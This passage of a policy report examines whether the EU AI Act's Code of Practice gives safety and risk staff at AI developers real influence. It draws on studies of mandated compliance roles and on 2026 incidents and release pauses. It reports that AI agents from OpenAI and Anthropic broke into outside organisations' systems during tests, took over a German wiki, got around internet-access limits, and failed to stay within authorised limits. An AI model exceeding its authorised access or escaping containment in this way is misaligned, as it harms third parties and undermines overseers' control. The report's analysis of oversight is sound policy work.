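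OpenAI's *Regulatory Operations Analyst* (2026), posted on 13 January, is a more junior job in Dublin, paying €142,000 to €180,000. It is in the Go To Market department, which is an odd choice because the analyst's work might slow sales. The analyst would process legal cases rather than manage severe risks. The duties include writing playbooks and decision trees for escalating cases, and applicants should know several laws, including the AI Act.

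Google's job advertisements come closest to combining the two kinds of work. *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* describes a job turning external rules into "launch and compliance practices", which includes defining criteria for outside auditors and overseeing government tests of models. Effective Altruism's job board lists a similar post. Someone who shapes launch procedures could have real influence, but both posts cover standards and governments in general, so the Code is at most one reason for them.

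Anthropic posted two of its job advertisements within three weeks of the AI Office gaining its power to fine, which fits the idea that enforcement prompts hiring. But fast-growing companies also hire lawyers for every market they enter. Even if enforcement did prompt the hiring, the advertisements show companies adding people who can prove compliance, not adding testers because of EU rules or giving existing testers more say.

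Accounts from staff would be better evidence than job advertisements, but no current or former employee of a signatory seems to have said publicly that the Code helped them delay a release, win a budget or get a risk taken seriously, or that it got in the way. The companies have not published headcounts for their safety teams before and after signing either. Confidentiality explains some of this silence, so it is only weak evidence that the Code made no difference.

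Academic research can't yet show whether compliance roles give safety staff more power. Deng and colleagues collected studies up to August 2025, the month the EU's duties for general-purpose AI began, and most of those studies concern older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because practices there may differ from those at established technology companies.

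### Mandated roles in other industries

Other laws have pushed companies to create similar roles for decades, with mixed results. In the most pessimistic research, Lauren Edelman, an American scholar of law and organisations, surveyed 346 organisations about what they did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left much of its meaning open. Many created offices and procedures as visible signs of compliance. Deng and colleagues cite her work to show how such structures can become disconnected from real reform. Courts can make this worse by accepting the structures as proof of good faith. Deng and colleagues suspect that something similar is beginning in AI.

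Better results come from the same area of law. *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, uses federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to compare three ways employers tried to bring more women and Black people into management. Some made particular people or committees responsible, others trained managers and gave them feedback, and others offered mentoring and networks.

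Making someone responsible led to the broadest gains, while training and feedback did the least. Training and mentoring also worked better in companies where someone was responsible for the results. Some programmes had stronger effects at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, which usually had to make a manager responsible for compliance. This is encouraging for Measure 8.1 because it suggests that assigning responsibility can matter even when the law requires it. However, the researchers could count managers every year, and nobody has an equally simple measure of how well a company manages the risk of losing control of a model.

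Corporate privacy officers are probably the closest comparison to safety staff in compliance roles. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, two law and technology scholars, interviewed privacy officers in the United States and several European countries, and found that those in the United States and Germany had the most influence. American officers gained standing because the rules were vague, regulators could enforce them unpredictably, and companies had to disclose data breaches, so executives needed someone to interpret what was expected. German law required many companies to appoint a privacy officer and protected that officer's independence. Privacy staff who mostly handled filings for a regulator had less influence on the business.

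The officers were describing their own importance, so their accounts call for some caution, and the legal scholar Ari Waldman later found symbolic compliance in privacy too. In Edelman's research, vague rules let employers define compliance in their own favour, whereas in the privacy research they gave power to the expert who interpreted them. The difference seems to depend on who interprets the rules and whether a regulator is likely to challenge the result. At OpenAI, the legal function now interprets the Code.

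For banks, the best-known study is by the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, who scored more than 70 large American bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis were less exposed to extreme losses and had fewer bad loans during the crisis.

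Banks largely chose these arrangements themselves, so cautious banks may have appointed stronger risk officers. But the study measured the officer's status as well as the title, the distinction that matters for Measure 8.1.

### Which conditions Commitment 8 contains

Together these studies suggest six conditions under which a compliance role has real influence. Commitment 8 contains some of them.

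| Condition | Where it seems to have mattered | In Commitment 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone specific is responsible | Diversity programmes | Yes, for four responsibilities |
| The person has high status | Banks | Partly: the model arrangement uses senior executives, but a company can choose another |
| The person has access to the board | Banks | Partly: clearest for assurance |
| The person has staff and money | Responsible-AI teams, by its absence | Yes, but without figures |
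| The person is hard to dismiss or overrule | German privacy officers | No |
| Someone outside checks the results | Diversity programmes, American privacy officers | No, though the AI Office can ask questions and fine under the Act |

The most serious gap is the lack of protection from dismissal, and EU lawmakers have filled this gap before. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company may not tell its data protection officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it, and the officer reports directly to top management. The Code has nothing comparable for a chief risk officer, since it mentions independence and non-retaliation only as signs of a healthy risk culture.

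California law partly makes up for this. Ganz and Koch explain in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law protects all employees from retaliation when they report internally or to the state's attorney general, and gives some of them much stronger rights to report catastrophic risks. They think the protections fall short as written, though the state could interpret them generously. The law is probably more useful than the Code to a tester in San Francisco who wants to challenge a launch, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a release.

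A signatory could close most of the gap itself by requiring board consent before anyone dismisses the executive who monitors risk, and by sending that executive's objections to the board before a launch. The company could write both steps into its Safety and Security Framework without any change to the Code.

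## How the arrangements worked when incidents and releases tested them

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests, just as the AI Office gained the power to demand answers and impose fines. The companies' conduct in the following months is better evidence of compliance capacity than their published frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their best-known incidents before the public heard of them. But OpenAI had been slow to act on early signs of trouble, and there seems to be no public account of a company holding back a model because of an EU rule.

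### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

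The AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on their Article 55 duties. The AI Office sent separate requests about copyright and training data to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with it. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received these separate requests, while Borak gives more than 30 as the total for all the requests.

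The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, said in October that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It is not public whether Meta or xAI received one.

Virkkunen had said earlier that the requests did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already held close talks with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission therefore seems to have sorted companies partly by how much they had been talking to it, which is related to signing the Code but not the same. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed all three chapters and voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI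 Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report. Signing may have made the earlier contacts friendlier, but it did not spare the two companies formal requests.

None of the reported questions is about the four risk responsibilities. The Commission published its study of Commitment 8 two months after the requests went out, so the AI Office may have wanted to settle what the measure means before asking about it. A company could probably have answered every question reported so far without showing that anyone holds the monitoring or assurance role.

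### The follow-up in November

On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about specific incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen revealed this to journalists in Lisbon. The AI Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which happened in Europe and which models were involved. It was still analysing the companies' answers to the August requests.

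Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. This is a serious criticism of the companies' monitoring, although she wants more information from them and so has some reason to emphasize what the Commission lacks.

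Accounts differ on what the August requests covered. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked them to the hacking incidents. Virkkunen's description suggests that they covered companies' general practices, and that questions about particular incidents came only in November. Her version is more likely to be right, since her own department sent the requests. If so, the AI Office sent OpenAI its first formal questions about the Hugging Face breach roughly fifteen weeks after OpenAI made it public.

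Virkkunen said that formal investigations were possible as a next step. No finding or fine seems to have followed by the beginning of December.

### What the Signatory Taskforce clarified

Signatories had some warning before the AI Office asked developers how they monitor models after release. Five weeks earlier, at the Signatory Taskforce's meeting on 17 July, the AI Office explained that evidence of how people use a model can be part of post-release monitoring under Measure 3.5 and should feed into the company's assessment of systemic risk. Digital Magazin describes this as a move from a single check before launch to continuous observation. A compliance officer who attended the meeting could have used those five weeks to prepare, which is a small practical benefit of signing.

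The meeting also dealt with "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company accept more risk from its own model because competitors have already released models that are about as dangerous. The AI Office said that companies may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and must meet strict requirements for evidence and procedure. According to Digital Magazin, the Office has not yet produced a final method for judging whether a competitor's model is comparable.

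This matters most for Google, whose framework allows this kind of reasoning. It also limits how far Anthropic can bring its competitors' behaviour into its criteria under the Code. A safety lead at either company can now object that the regulator expects strong evidence before anyone uses that argument. The Code gives safety staff few other specific things to cite in a dispute about a release. No company has said that it changed a decision as a result.

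On copyright, the AI Office told signatories to publish information about their web crawlers and how those crawlers follow robots.txt. This work falls to copyright lawyers and web engineers and has little to do with risk-management roles.

### A small regulator

In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In July, The Next Web put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These counts may overlap. By any of them, the staff who handle the most capable models only slightly outnumber the companies that received requests in August.

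Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned in Euronews (2026) against devoting all of European regulators' small staff to cyberattacks and loss of control because those risks make headlines. She wants enforcement to cover fundamental rights and risks to society too. Before the enforcement powers began, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* complained that European regulators could examine the most capable models only if companies offered access.

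OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, but their signatures were a poor guide to how readily they would open their models to officials. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Around the same time, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency about its Claude Mythos model, reportedly because of the short notice, according to IAPP. By June, Anthropic had offered the agency access to the model, Agence Europe reports.

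The Commission depends less on such offers now. Detailed rules on how providers must give evaluators access took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission says it can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company and OpenAI promised to match it, so the regulator is again taking up an idea that companies had already adopted.

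The AI Office's slow start doesn't prove that it is weak. Its powers were three weeks old when it sent the first requests, and a carefully prepared case is more likely to survive a challenge in court. But the Code helps safety staff mainly if their managers expect a regulator to check. In the first four months, a manager could reasonably have concluded that the regulator's questions would be late and general.

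### Whether the law covered the incidents

Lawyers disagree about whether the companies had to report the test breaches. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, argues that the exemption probably covers the breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal test, and a model it had never released carried out most of the breach. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing, according to Bot Mutiny.

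Herbosch (2026), writing with Hannes Bastians in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues instead that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch sits on the Commission's expert panel, so he knows the regulator's thinking well but is not an outsider. DIGITAL SME points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on sale in Europe, was also involved in the breach, which supports his view.

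An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. This is sensible policy, since harm to a European customer is the same whether or not the model was for sale. The Act's text supports it less clearly, and a court may have to decide.

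California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report certain incidents, but LawAI finds it far from clear whether this incident triggered any existing duty.

OpenAI therefore had a reasonable argument for not reporting the breach to the Commission, and it reported it anyway. This is perhaps the best sign in the episode that the European arrangements affected conduct, because OpenAI had a contact at the AI Office and had promised under the Code to report. But the breach was about to become public, so OpenAI had little to lose by reporting it early.

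### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They gained full control of at least one machine in its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. Under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach is a serious incident, so this one qualifies if the Act covers it.

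OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, by Foo, reports that Commission officials told Reuters both companies had informed them before going public. The AI Office therefore heard within about two days of OpenAI's discovery, while the Code allows five days for a cybersecurity breach. It is unclear whether that first contact counted as the formal initial report.

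OpenAI's handling of the weeks before the breach looks much worse. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the models in OpenAI's tests had reached the open internet by 26 May, and an internal team had noticed. The breach came more than six weeks later. OpenAI accepted in its August report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

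On 28 May, two days after the models reached the internet, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which doesn't identify who decides whether an event is reportable. An outsider would expect that gap to lead to what happened that summer. A team saw something worrying, but the public record doesn't show whether the company failed to pass the warning to someone with the authority to stop the tests or failed to treat it as urgent.

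In OpenAI's defence, staff who see a model reach the internet during a test may not foresee an attack on another company. OpenAI also published a detailed account of its failures, which it didn't have to do.

### The German wiki and the Australian portal

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and exchanged about 18,000 posts on it. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the case on 5 September and filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before saying anything publicly.

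A Commission spokesman confirmed that the report had arrived but wouldn't say when, so outsiders can't judge whether it was on time. It is also unclear which deadline applied, if any. Nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so the case may not have been a serious incident under the Code. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning of its model's role, and a report filed after the public confirmation would have been weeks late.

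In June, OpenAI's agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, ten to forty days later. Whether this was a serious incident depends on what the agents saw or changed. The Code's deadlines don't cover reports to the Australian government, so OpenAI didn't break them. But even ten days is twice the Code's limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, which suggests that OpenAI did not handle all incidents as quickly as the one at Hugging Face.

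Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could not have kept the breach secret for long. In the other two cases, OpenAI seems to have had more control over when to disclose, and it took longer to do so. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, and the wiki and portal breaches may have been harder to investigate.

The Code's deadlines would not correct this, because they start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a company that monitors its agents poorly has a later deadline than one that monitors them well. Virkkunen's remark that companies don't always know what their agents do describes the same weakness.

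### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anadolu Agency's report that month, the tests went back to April. If the first breach was in April, Anthropic took about three months to find and disclose it. The Commission learned of the breaches before the public did, but it is unclear how long Anthropic had known by then, so we can't tell whether it met the five-day limit.

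Google and Meta have also had breaches during tests, but much less is public about them. Borak lists Meta's among the incidents that preceded the August requests. Neither company is known to have reported one to the AI Office, though the Commission doesn't normally announce such reports. Meta is bound only by Article 55's looser requirement to report "without undue delay", and only if the Act covers breaches during testing.

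| Incident | Serious incident under the Code? | AI Office told? | Delay against the Code's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act covers tests | Yes, before 21 July | Within about two days of discovery, against a limit of five |
| OpenAI: German wiki, spring | Doubtful, because no harm is known | Yes, on an undisclosed date | Unknown; possibly weeks late if five days applied |
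| OpenAI: Medicare portal, June | Unclear | Not publicly confirmed | Australian government told at least ten days after discovery |
| Anthropic: three organisations, from April | Probably for any serious breach, with the same doubt about tests | Yes, before 30 July | Unknown, because the date of discovery is unclear |
| Google and Meta: test breaches | Too little is public | Not publicly confirmed | Unknown; the Code's limits don't bind Meta |

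### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its work several times after the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its Preparedness Framework, for cyber offence. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in a late stage of training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

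On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said that only a small group of testers would get access to its full cyber abilities. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. The rule that led OpenAI to restrict Astra comes from a policy it first published in 2023, so the Code didn't create it. The Code's own rule on acceptable risk may also have influenced the decision somewhat.

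Later that month OpenAI paused training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around limits on internet access. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

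The AI Office's questions probably did not prompt the first pauses, which OpenAI announced on 7 and 18 August, before the Office sent its requests on 24 August. The prospect of fines from 2 August could have played a part, and the September pause came after the requests. But Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI also faced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The breach would probably have forced a pause even at a company with no regulator.

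### The model OpenAI shelved

The strongest evidence that a safety concern changed a release came on 28 September. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

The company shelved a flagship model weeks before launch, citing a safety test result. That meets most of the standard for showing that a safety function has real influence, because someone ran the tests, the results reached people who could act on them, and the company gave up revenue by shelving the model.

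The public accounts don't identify those people. They credit the decision to OpenAI as a company and don't mention whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, whether leadership agreed willingly, or whether the Safety and Security Committee or the Irish directors were consulted. An outsider can't tell whether the advisory group insisted and leadership gave way, which would mean OpenAI's safety function has a lot of power, or whether the chief executive feared another scandal, which would mean the function mostly supplied information.

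Companies also have commercial reasons to hold back a model that ignores its limits. Business customers don't want an agent that does things they haven't authorised, and OpenAI had just spent a summer apologising for agents that did. OpenAI could therefore have stopped the launch because of the test result, even if no one there had a formal right to object.

### Anthropic's pause and Meta's delay

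Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), followed the breaches disclosed a month earlier. The Responsible Scaling Officer presumably made or approved the decision, but the public record doesn't confirm it.

This pause shows some capacity to stop work, but less than a cancelled launch would. Pausing some training environments delays work and tries researchers' patience, but Anthropic still released new models on 1 and 22 September.

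Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He cited the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, so he had a reason to present Meta as already careful. Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer approves releases, but Zuckerberg did not say who decided on the delay or whether the Director of Alignment and Risk had asked for it.

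| Decision | Stated ground | Who decided | EU duty credited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training pauses, August | Possible Critical cyber ability; stronger controls needed | OpenAI, with no office named | No |
| OpenAI: wider pause, September | Agents going beyond their limits | OpenAI, with no office named | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI, with no office named | No |
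| Anthropic: evaluations and training environments paused, August | Improving alignment and security | Anthropic, with no office named | No |
| Meta: Muse model delayed | Safety and security concerns | Meta, as described by Zuckerberg | No |

The companies did not credit the EU, but this is only modest evidence that its rules played no part. American companies had political reasons not to mention the rules, and a lawyer might advise against linking a pause to a legal duty in case it sounded like an admission. The Act has the least reach over training and internal testing, where most of these pauses happened.

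Meta's delay is harder to dismiss, because Meta had refused to sign the Code but made the same kind of decision as two signatories, in the same season and for similar reasons. The Act itself may still have had an effect, but a company evidently didn't need to sign the Code to hold back a model.

The clearest case in this period of a government keeping a model from customers came from the United States. Euronews reported in August that US export controls, applied because of concerns about cyber abilities, had led to the withdrawal of a model based on Claude Mythos. The AI Office can restrict a model in the EU, but it had not publicly used that power by the beginning of December.
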